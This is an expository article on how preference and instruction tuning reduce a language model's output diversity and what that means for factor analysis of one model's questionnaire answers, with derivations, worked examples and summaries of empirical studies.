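# Loss of output diversity after preference tuning and its effect on factor analysis within a single language model

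## One language model treated as a population of respondents

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 with intelligence tests, and psychologists have since applied it to personality questionnaires. The Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) are factors. The method starts from a table of answers with one row per respondent and one column per item, which is a question or task. Factors summarise how the columns vary together across rows.

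Researchers now apply factor analysis to large language models, usually treating each model as one row of the data. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, extracted three factors from 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in ten standard tests across 156 models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one component that accounts for 47.1% of the variance in the scores.

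All of these factors describe differences between models, and those differences can have causes that don't vary within a single model, such as size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in test scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. A single model has only one parameter count, so however much size explains across hundreds of models, it can't explain why one model does well on one item and badly on another.

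In people, too, the factor structure of a group can differ from the structure within each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, cite simulations in which a model with one or two factors was an excellent fit for the group even though each simulated person had a different factor structure. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, analyzed real data from 101 young adults who each did nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days. An index of how evenly all nine tasks share one dimension, with a maximum of 3, was 2.93 for differences between people. For one person's variation across days it was 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as practice. For almost all the tasks, the between-person correlations predicted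 these detrended daily fluctuations no better than the person's own average did.

To find the factor structure of one model, an analyst needs variation among that model's responses. Analysts usually get it from a *within-model population*, a set of response records from one model that they treat as if each came from a different respondent.

### Three ways to build the rows

The invented numbers below are answers to a four-item questionnaire, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Any of three procedures could have produced these five rows, and a reader could not tell from the numbers which one did.

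| Row | Repeated sampling | Prompt variants | Personas | "I talk a lot" | "I enjoy parties" | "I keep my desk tidy" | "I plan ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | run 1 | English | nurse, 58 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | run 2 | German | student, 20 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | run 3 | Spanish | farmer, 44 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | run 4 | Polish | drummer, 31 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | run 5 | Korean | clerk, 63 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

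In repeated sampling, the researcher sends a model the same prompt many times, and each completed questionnaire becomes a row of data. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected about 400 completed questionnaires per model this way in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*. The rows differ only through randomness in the model's answers and any settings the researcher changes between runs.

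Prompt variants change a part of the prompt that does not describe a person, such as the wording or the language. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) compared Big Five scores across nine questionnaire languages. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues varied the prompt by fixing the first answer of a 60-item questionnaire at one of its five options. The model then answered the other 59 items with its earlier answers in view.

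A persona is a description of a person that the model has to answer as. Sühr and colleagues used short ones, with lines such as "I love to hike". Newer studies use data from real people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one respondent in the European Social Survey. In place of a description, *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) gives the model a real respondent's answers to one questionnaire and has it fill in a different one.

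Persona studies often draw more than one answer per persona, which mixes the first procedure with the third, but most of the variation in answers comes from the persona text. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports results for one item across 31 models, with 20 draws for each of 30 personas. On a five-point scale, repeated draws for the same persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points.

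It is much less clear whether personas can produce differences in *ability*. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) had 42 models take a reading test under low-, middle- and high-proficiency personas. Only 8 scored in the intended order. The study used generic role prompts and no random sampling, so it doesn't show whether a detailed account of what a student does and doesn't know would work better.

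### The factor model

For a single row, the factor model is

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the row's answers, one per item, each measured from that item's average. The list f holds the respondent's positions on the factors, and there are fewer factors than items. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of *loadings*, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. A loading is how much the expected answer changes when the factor rises by one unit. The list e holds the part of each answer that the factors don't account for.

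Nobody observes f, so the analyst can't fit this equation row by row as an ordinary regression. What the analyst can do is work out which variances and covariances the equation implies for the whole table. If the leftovers are uncorrelated with the factors, these are

Σ = ΛΦΛ' + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix of the items, with each item's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. Φ (phi) is the covariance matrix of the factors, Λ' is Λ with rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the leftovers. In the standard model, Ψ is diagonal, so the leftovers of different items do not vary together. All covariance between items must then come from the factors.

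In the invented table the two sociability items correlate at 0.80, the two orderliness items also at 0.80, and every correlation across the pairs is exactly zero. Two uncorrelated factors reproduce this. On standardised items (each rescaled to a variance of 1), a covariance between two items on the same factor equals the product of their loadings, so if the loadings within a pair are equal, each must be the square root of 0.80, or about 0.89. The square of the loading, 0.80, is the item's *common variance*, the part that it shares with other items through the factor. The remaining 0.20 is its *unique variance*. Unique variance has two ingredients, differences specific to that item and *sampling noise*, the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. With one answer per cell the analyst cannot tell them apart. (Five rows are of course far too few for a real analysis.)

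An *exploratory* factor analysis estimates every loading freely, and the analyst then interprets the resulting factors. A *confirmatory* analysis starts from a theory and fixes some loadings at zero, such as the loading of "I talk a lot" on orderliness, then checks how closely the implied Σ matches the observed one. Confirmatory analysis is more informative when someone claims that a language model has the same traits as people, because it can fail, while exploratory analysis nearly always returns some factors.

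Many studies also report *Cronbach's alpha*, an index of how consistently the items of a scale vary together. For p items,

α = p/(p − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where the total score is the sum of a row's answers. Before computing it, the analyst flips items worded in the opposite direction, so that a 5 on "I am quiet" becomes a 1. If items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. The two sociability items have variances of 2.5 each and their sum has a variance of 9, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 5/9) = 0.89. For all four items together it is 0.57. That is lower but well above zero, although the four items measure two unrelated things. Alpha can't count factors, and a high value is no evidence that a scale measures what its name promises.

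### From probabilities to answers

A language model responds to "I enjoy parties" by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), not by retrieving a stored answer. A sampling procedure then picks one token. For a five-point item, the possible responses can be described by five probabilities, one for each option, if one ignores refusals and stray text.

*Temperature* is a setting that adjusts these probabilities before the pick. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.60 to "agree", 0.30 to "neutral" and 0.10 to "disagree" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, and repeated sampling yields identical rows.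 Temperature does not change the ranking of the options, and an option with almost no probability stays rare at any ordinary setting.

*Answer entropy* measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here Σ means a sum over the answer options, and p is the probability of each option. Entropy is zero when the answer never changes and 2.32 bits when five options are equally likely. The example above has an entropy of 0.86 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 1.30 at 1 and 1.50 at 2. Because entropy describes each item separately, two models with the same entropy on every item can still have very different correlations between items, and factor analysis uses those correlations.

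The probabilities come from training, which for most chat models has several stages. The first produces a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Kearns describes success at this task as predicting words in a way that matches their distribution in real language. Where writers disagree, a good base model should therefore spread its probability across their different views. Given a questionnaire item, it continues the text as such a document might continue, which may not be with an answer.

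The next stage is *instruction tuning*, further training on example instructions and answers, after which the model reliably answers questions put to it. *Preference tuning* then trains the model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher, so the target changes from what people write to what raters like. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Below, a *tuned model* is one that has gone through either kind of tuning or both. Outsiders can't always find out which kind a model has had, and Burnell and colleagues had to leave the preference-tuning entry blank for two of their 29 models.

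### A population or one individual?

Factor analysis within a single model treats its answers as coming from many respondents, and researchers have not settled whether this makes sense. A model might resemble a population because its training text came from countless people, so each sampled answer could be a draw from something like their distribution. But it has only one set of parameters, which may have merged all those people into a single average character. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* raises a possibility in between, a handful of clusters that each behave consistently. Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is an individual or a population, then analysed their models both ways. Peereboom and colleagues assumed a population but acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong.

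Some evidence suggests that models differ from each other as individuals do. In *Machine individuality*, Wulff (2026) analysed 74.9 million word ratings from 10 models and found that, on average, 16.9% of the variation was idiosyncratic to the model and not explained by response habits or random noise. This only weakly supports treating a model as an individual rather than a population, because two human populations can also differ in stable ways.

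Measuring one individual once gives a single row of data. Each column then has one entry, with no variance and no covariance with other columns, so there is no covariance matrix to factor. Repeated measurements supply more rows. Psychologists have long factor-analysed repeated measurements of one person, and Borsboom and colleagues treat such replications as the minimum for any claim about structure within a person. But people remember earlier sessions, so the replications are never fully independent. Borsboom and colleagues cite an old thought experiment in which the tester brainwashes the subject between trials. For a language model, starting a new session with no stored memory has the same effect.

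Repeated sampling is a better-controlled design than anything available for humans, but any factors it yielded would describe fluctuation around one prompt. Factors from personas would instead describe how the model portrays differences between people. Neither set of factors is obviously "the model's personality", so a researcher who uses that phrase needs to say whether the rows of data are repeated samples or personas.

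Either way, the rows have to differ in more than one direction. If all five rows of the table read 4, 4, 3, 3, every covariance would be zero and every correlation undefined. The differences between rows come from the model's answer probabilities, which preference tuning shifts toward the answers that raters like. How does the factor solution change when training narrows the answers, and do the remaining factors describe the model's traits and abilities or its training?

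## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

Preference tuning starts with comparisons. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score, its reward. The common assumption about how rewards relate to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

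Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. If A's reward is 0.5 higher, about 62% of raters prefer A.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Training on reward alone could push the model into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

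In this formula, y is a response, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model, which has usually already had instruction tuning. E[r(y)] is the average reward of π's responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over π's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly the formula penalises this divergence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains directly on the pairs of responses without a reward model. It has the same optimum, so the argument below covers both methods.

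### The optimum, with an example

Which probabilities would maximise this objective exactly? Both terms are averages over π's responses, so they can go into a single average:

−β × E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) ) ]

The products π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

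The objective then equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π* itself. For any two answers, this means

odds of A to B after tuning = odds before tuning × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the starting model answers an item with A 60% of the time and B 40%, that A's reward is higher by 0.5, and that β is 0.1. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^5, or about 148, which raises them from 1.5:1 to about 223:1. The probability of A rises to about 99.6%. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the answer, which is the product of the two probabilities, falls from 0.24 to about 0.004. Among 400 completed questionnaires, roughly the number that Peereboom and colleagues collected per model, about two would contain the answer B.

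The strength of the penalty matters a great deal:

| β | Odds of A to B | Probability of A | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 1.5 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

The raters in this example have a mild preference, but when β is 0.1, both answers keep at least a 10% share only if 44% to 54% of raters prefer A. Outside that range one answer nearly disappears, and it can be the one the starting model gave more often. If 62% of raters preferred B, for example, the tuned model would answer B about 99% of the time. Raising the temperature doesn't help much. At a temperature of 2, the tuned model in the table's last row would answer A 94% of the time, and getting back to 60% would take a temperature of about 13.

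No answer's probability ever reaches exactly zero, because the formula multiplies a positive starting probability by a positive number. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true in the strict sense that every answer remains possible, but an answer can still be so rare that it appears only twice in a few hundred questionnaires, which is too few for an analyst to do much with.

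### Is collapse built into the objective?

The same result can be stated in terms of raters' preferences instead of rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the optimum multiplies the model's starting odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state this as a proposition for two outcomes in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. If two answers were equally likely at the start, 80% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

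Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. The penalty combines an entropy term that rewards variety with a cross-entropy term that keeps responses probable under the starting model, and a single weight, β, controls both. They propose giving the entropy term its own weight, α. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the 60/40 example ends at 63% for A, close to the raters' 62%. In defence of the usual objective, they also note that some disagreement between raters is just error, and siding heavily with the majority then cancels mistakes, as a vote would. That defence is reasonable for questions with a right answer, but it has little force for an item like "I enjoy parties", where people can give different answers without being mistaken.

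GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at common settings, even perfect training with unlimited computing power would often not produce a diverse model, meaning one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability. If two answers are equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10^43 times as probable when the KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.001. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which is often suggested as a way to preserve diversity, leads to a different family of optima but doesn't solve the problem. Diversity depends mainly on the strength of the penalty relative to the differences in reward and in starting probability.

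They also show that when two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds don't change at any β. The objective therefore never lifts a rare answer above an equally good common one, and it doesn't suppress the rare answer further.

A rival account puts the cause elsewhere. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that maximising average reward is itself the problem and that the KL penalty only pushes back. They study how probabilities move during training. The log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

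p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. An answer that the model already gives often gets a larger push than an equally good rare one, which makes it more frequent, which makes its next push larger still.

Most of this dispute is about which term causes the narrowing. A very large β would keep the model at its starting probabilities, and a β of zero would leave only the highest-reward answers, so the penalty protects variety, but very little at the usual strengths. The accounts differ more on equally rewarded answers. With the penalty in place and training run to its optimum, these answers keep their starting odds relative to each other. Without a penalty, the more common one gains on the other as long as some worse answers remain (if every answer earns the same reward, a is zero for all of them and their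 probabilities don't change). Some developers leave the penalty out, so both cases occur in practice.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to questionnaires. The formula describes the end point of training on the developer's prompts, and real training may stop well short of it. Preference data consists mostly of requests for help, and none of these papers reports how a reward model scores "agree" compared with "neutral" on a personality item. In theory, small preferences can be enough to remove most of the variance, but whether they have done so for a given item has to be measured.

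### Typical text, example answers and chat templates

Ties shouldn't narrow at all under the penalised objective, yet tuned models also narrow where no answer is better than another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer one explanation, which is that raters like familiar text. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

plus noise. (This α is a different quantity from the entropy weight above.) The first term is how good the response really is, and the second is a bonus for being typical, with the base model's own probability as the measure of typicality. To estimate the bonus they took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public dataset of ratings, where both members of a pair had the same score for correctness, and checked whether raters still found the more typical one more helpful. They did. *Verbalized Sampling* gives estimates of α of 0.57 with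 one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

Putting this reward into the optimum raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, so two equally good answers that started at 60% and 40% would end at about 94% and 6%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the estimates of α come from ratings of long responses and may not be on the same scale as a reward model's scores. Still, they show how one of two equally good answers can become much more likely than the other without any error in the reward model or the training.

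Instruction tuning can also narrow answers, although it involves no reward. It trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers, so if one or two other models wrote most of them, the tuned model will learn a narrow range.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give evidence that the effect can occur without preference tuning. They told models to answer according to stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B, and called each model 200 times per target. They then computed the *total variation distance* between the answers and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Averaged over five targets, Mistral-7B-v0.3 had a distance of 0.20 as a base model and 0.45 after tuning. Its developer describes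 that tuning as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The prompt format may also narrow a model's answers. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured templates reduce the range of meanings and topics in the output of instruction-tuned models, though the study compared chat templates with only one simpler format. The finding complicates most comparisons between base and tuned models, because researchers normally give the tuned model a template and the base model plain text.

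Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the difference between a tuned model's parameters and its base model's, then adding varying amounts of that difference back to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the target was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95. Templates may well add to the narrowing, but here it appeared with no change of template. Some kinds of further training don't produce it. A version of the same base model trained on trillions of extra tokens of non-instruction text had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

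### Which training stage loses the diversity

Kirk and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs more alike, both for a single input and across different inputs. Later researchers attributed the loss of diversity to various training steps. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured diversity after each step in one model family, Olmo 3, whose developer publishes the model from every stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, code, stories and contested opinions. Their main measure converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the distances between pairs of vectors.

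Two of the Olmo 3 lines, Think and Instruct, went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Think reasons at length before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The table also includes two smaller stage-by-stage comparisons. In the lower two rows, higher numbers mean narrower or less accurate sampling.

| Models and measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After further reinforcement learning |
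|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, diversity of meaning kept | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, diversity of meaning kept | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo-2, distance from stated probabilities | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Mistral to Zephyr, questions with only one kind of answer | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | – |

Instruction tuning caused nearly all of the Think line's loss. It used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models and removed 62% of the base model's diversity, while DPO removed only another 4 points. The developer started the Instruct line from the instruction-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity. A second round of instruction tuning, on examples from a wider range of sources, raised this to 62%. DPO then removed most of that gain, lowering diversity to 39%, and it ended at 34%. Comparing the Instruct line only with the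 base model therefore makes instruction tuning seem to remove more diversity than DPO, at 38 points against 23.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the training data determines where the loss happens. The training lines they compared differ in several ways at once, so their evidence shows only an association, though the explanation is plausible. It also fits the results for six Olmo 3 models that skipped instruction and preference tuning and had only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Sinha and colleagues' argument implies that Olmo 3's final stage should reduce diversity the most, because it has no KL penalty, but at the training length the developer used, it mostly did not. A large exception is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the last stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base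 model's diversity.

OLMo-2, an earlier model family, is more relevant to questionnaires because Jang and colleagues tested it with fixed answer options. Instruction tuning and DPO narrowed its answers about equally (increases of 0.085 and 0.090), and the final stage added a smaller increase. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss to DPO rather than instruction tuning, based on its Zephyr results. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% supports that for Zephyr, but both percentages are small, and Tulu-3, which also went through DPO, reached only 0.5%.

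Another way to isolate preference tuning is to compare models that share a base and differ mainly in whether they had it. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In four pairs, the model without preference tuning had instruction tuning or a similar kind of fine-tuning. In the fifth, it was the plain Llama 2 base model, so that pair can't separate the effects of the two kinds of tuning. For most of the preference-tuned models, the ratings came from another AI model instead of people.

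The researchers built populations of simulated people from each model, much as a factor analyst would, by raising the temperature, putting a persona before the question, or replacing the persona with unrelated or scrambled text. In one task, each simulated person named the colour they associate with a word, twice for each of 199 words. The difference between one person's two answers shows how much that person varies, and the difference between different people's answers shows how much the population varies. If the two amounts match, the population is no more diverse than one person answering at random. The diversity score is the gap between the two amounts, and it averages 15.8 for human participants. In the other task, simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians is more similar to a third, and the researchers estimated how likely it is that the population holds more than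 one concept of each animal or politician.

No model reached human diversity on these tasks, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their partners. This is good evidence that preference tuning removes some diversity beyond what instruction tuning has already removed, although the pattern didn't hold in every comparison and all ten models are small and old by now. The colour score is useful for factor analysis because random noise alone can't raise it, but it measures one word at a time and so contains no information about correlations.

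### How narrow fixed-choice answers become

Factor analysis usually works on ratings or right-or-wrong scores, so the most relevant measurements come from tasks where the model picks from a short list. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and N, with N from 5 to 100. He computed the probability of each integer directly from the model instead of sampling answers and counting them. This removes sampling error and shows that any narrowing is in the model's own probabilities rather than the procedure that picks tokens.

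Fifteen models gave usable answers in both their base and tuned versions, and in all 15 the tuned version's answers were further from an even spread. With 30 possible answers, gemma-3-4b's total variation distance from an even spread was 0.135 before tuning and 0.966 after, where the maximum possible is 0.967. When Ansari started the tuned model's reply with "Answer: ", the model gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000. The base version of OLMo-2-7B came closest to even, at 0.063. The tuned models were prompted with a chat template and the base models with two worked examples, so the template may account for part of the gap.

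The results for multiples of 10 suggest that tuning does more than sharpen a base model's existing preferences. Excluding the endpoints of the range, base models gave these numbers between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share of the probability, while tuned models gave them between 0.00 and 0.12 times. Since base models showed no bias against these numbers, tuning must have introduced it. Tuning did strengthen an existing bias against the endpoints, 1 and N, which base models already avoided somewhat and tuned models almost never chose. If something similar happens with rating scales, a tuned model's most likely answer may partly reflect a preference that tuning introduced, not only one it strengthened.

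Requests for numbers are unusual questions, but they are a clean test because every answer is equally good. Tuning also makes models worse at drawing from *stated* probabilities. Over the five targets used by Jang and colleagues, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, and it also rose for Mistral. The base models all failed the two targets with unequal probabilities over five options. In one case tuning helped. When asked for 70% A and 30% B, the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the target, while its base model was off by 0.15.

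Their test with survey questions is closest to what a factor analyst would do. It used five-point items from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, and personas built from six demographic attributes. GPT-4o answered 20 items as each of 5 personas, and the researchers repeated each combination 50 times at a temperature of 1. The answer never changed in 57 of the 100 combinations, and in 80 it was the same in more than 90% of the calls. The average entropy was about 0.2 bits, or 9% of the maximum of 2.32. The test did not include a base version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much of this narrowness came from tuning.

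A frozen cell contributes no variance when the rows are repeated samples, but when the rows are personas, answers can still vary because five perfectly consistent personas can disagree with one another. *Plausible but Not Valid* found a similarly small spread between repeated draws for one persona, so the pattern isn't limited to GPT-4o.

The model can often describe variation it fails to produce. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities in a single reply, they were off from the stated targets by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.52 when it had to answer one call at a time. On the survey items, its description of how Americans would answer was off by 0.22, while the pooled answers of 100 personas were off by 0.46. So preference and instruction tuning don't necessarily erase what a model has learned about human disagreement. But a list of percentages for each item can't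 be used to compute correlations between items, because it doesn't show how each respondent answered.

Liu compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on open questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. He drew ten answers to each question from each model and grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned model.

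This result depends heavily on the model and on the definition of a group. Answers from the tuned Llama-3.2-3B formed a single group for 5.5% of questions, and those from the tuned Mistral-7B did so for 1.0%. In a larger run with 790 questions, the rate for a tuned model was 40% when Liu grouped answers by wording and 79% when he grouped them by meaning. At a temperature of 1.5, the wording-based rate was still 38%. Liu also compared a base model with a finished product, so his results can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the instruction tuning before it.

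### Losses that are smaller, or that are improvements

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on open and controversial questions. The chat model's answers were much more alike, but the content it left out tended to be unhelpful. Its answers to controversial questions were also more than ten times as long as the base model's and often covered several viewpoints. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from filtering out unhelpful content and merging several viewpoints into one answer.

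That is reassuring for someone who reads the answers, but it helps a factor analyst much less. Lake and colleagues also sorted answers to yes-or-no questions by the position they took, and found that the chat model's position varied less between samples because it so often took both sides. A rating scale doesn't allow an answer that argues both sides, so a model with that habit might repeatedly choose the midpoint. On a five-point scale, many people's different views would then all be recorded as 3s. This is a guess, because they didn't test rating scales.

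Diversity can appear to rise or fall after tuning, depending on how it is measured. In the Olmo 3 study, variety of wording stayed level or rose while variety of meaning fell. On a story-writing task, the Think line's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Narrowing is also not guaranteed for every model and dataset. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found models whose outputs were more varied than the target.

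On tasks with right answers, diversity drops partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems.

Training that improves a model's accuracy still reduces the variance between its attempts. The Olmo 3 base model solved GSM8K problems in 56% of its attempts, and the finished Think model in 93%. For right-or-wrong scores, that caps the average variance between repeated attempts at one problem at 0.25 for the base model and 0.07 for the Think model. Yet every model in the study solved at least 94% of the problems within 16 attempts, so the base model could solve most of them but solved them unreliably. A factor analysis of ability within one model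 would have to use this kind of variation between attempts, which better training reduces. Karouzos and colleagues didn't examine correlations between problems, so their results don't show whether either model's failures have any factor structure.

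## Which variation factor analysis uses

Factors account only for the covariance between items, so training that makes a model's answers vary less does not always weaken the factors. The effect depends on which part of the variation the training removes.

### Covariance within and between prompts

Let P be the prompt behind a row of data, including any persona. The covariance between the answers to items i and j then splits into two terms:

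Cov(Xi, Xj) = E[Cov(Xi, Xj | P)] + Cov(E[Xi | P], E[Xj | P])

Here E means an average, and "| P" means that the prompt is held fixed. The first term is the covariance between the two answers over repeated runs of one prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is the covariance, across prompts, between the two answers' averages for each prompt. Statisticians call this identity the *law of total covariance*.

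Suppose half of a researcher's personas are outgoing and half are quiet. On both "I talk a lot" and "I enjoy parties", the outgoing ones average 4 and the quiet ones average 2, so the second term is 1. Suppose each answer also varies around its persona's average with a variance of 0.5, and this noise is independent between the items. Each item then has a total variance of 1.5, and the correlation between the items is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Without the noise, the correlation would be 1. If the two kinds of persona had the same averages, the correlation would be 0, however much the answers varied.

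Sampling noise is independent across items when the researcher asks each item in a separate call. The model has no record of its other answers, so for a fixed prompt, one answer carries no information about another. (This assumes the calls don't reuse the same random numbers, which could happen if the researcher fixes one random seed for a whole row.) The first term is then zero, so sampling noise adds only unique variance, and all shared variation must come from differences between prompts or personas. A population built by repeating a single prompt in separate calls has no such differences, so both terms are zero and there is no factor to find, even if the answers to every item vary.

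The second term includes every difference between the prompts, intended or not. A difference that affects only one item adds to that item's unique variance, but one that affects many items can become a factor. In *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, Meredith (1993) pooled the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 ability tests. Three factors fitted the pooled data poorly and four fitted acceptably, but the fourth was almost uninterpretable to anyone who didn't know that it represented sex differences. Pooling questionnaires in several languages or prompt formats could add a factor to a within-model population in the same way.

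### Asking all the items in one call

If the model fills in the whole questionnaire in one call, its later answers depend on its earlier ones, so the first term of the decomposition can be large. Suppose that, with the prompt fixed, a model answers yes to the first of two yes-or-no items half the time. It answers yes to the second 70% of the time after a yes and 30% of the time after a no. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, each item has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0.10. The correlation is therefore 0.40, although every row comes from the same prompt.

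This covariance is the first item's variance multiplied by the 40-point difference between 70% and 30%, so it is zero unless the first answer varies. If training made the first answer yes 99% of the time and changed nothing else, the correlation would fall to about 0.09.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how strongly one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models. He put a yes or a no in the model's previous turn, then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" after "Is chess a sport?". The *coupling* is the change in the log-odds of a yes to the second question when the first answer switches from no to yes. In the invented example it would be about 1.7. Real couplings can be positive or negative.

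Most of the effect depended on a single direction in each model's internal activations, and the model used that same direction across topics. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. A mechanism that links answers across topics might look like a broad factor in a one-call questionnaire. This is speculative, and Armstrong left the consequences for simulated surveys to later work.

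Instruction tuning also changed the effect. Shifting the activations by a fixed amount along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions in three base models and for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. A questionnaire given in one call could therefore produce different correlations before and after tuning even if tuning didn't change how the model responds to personas.

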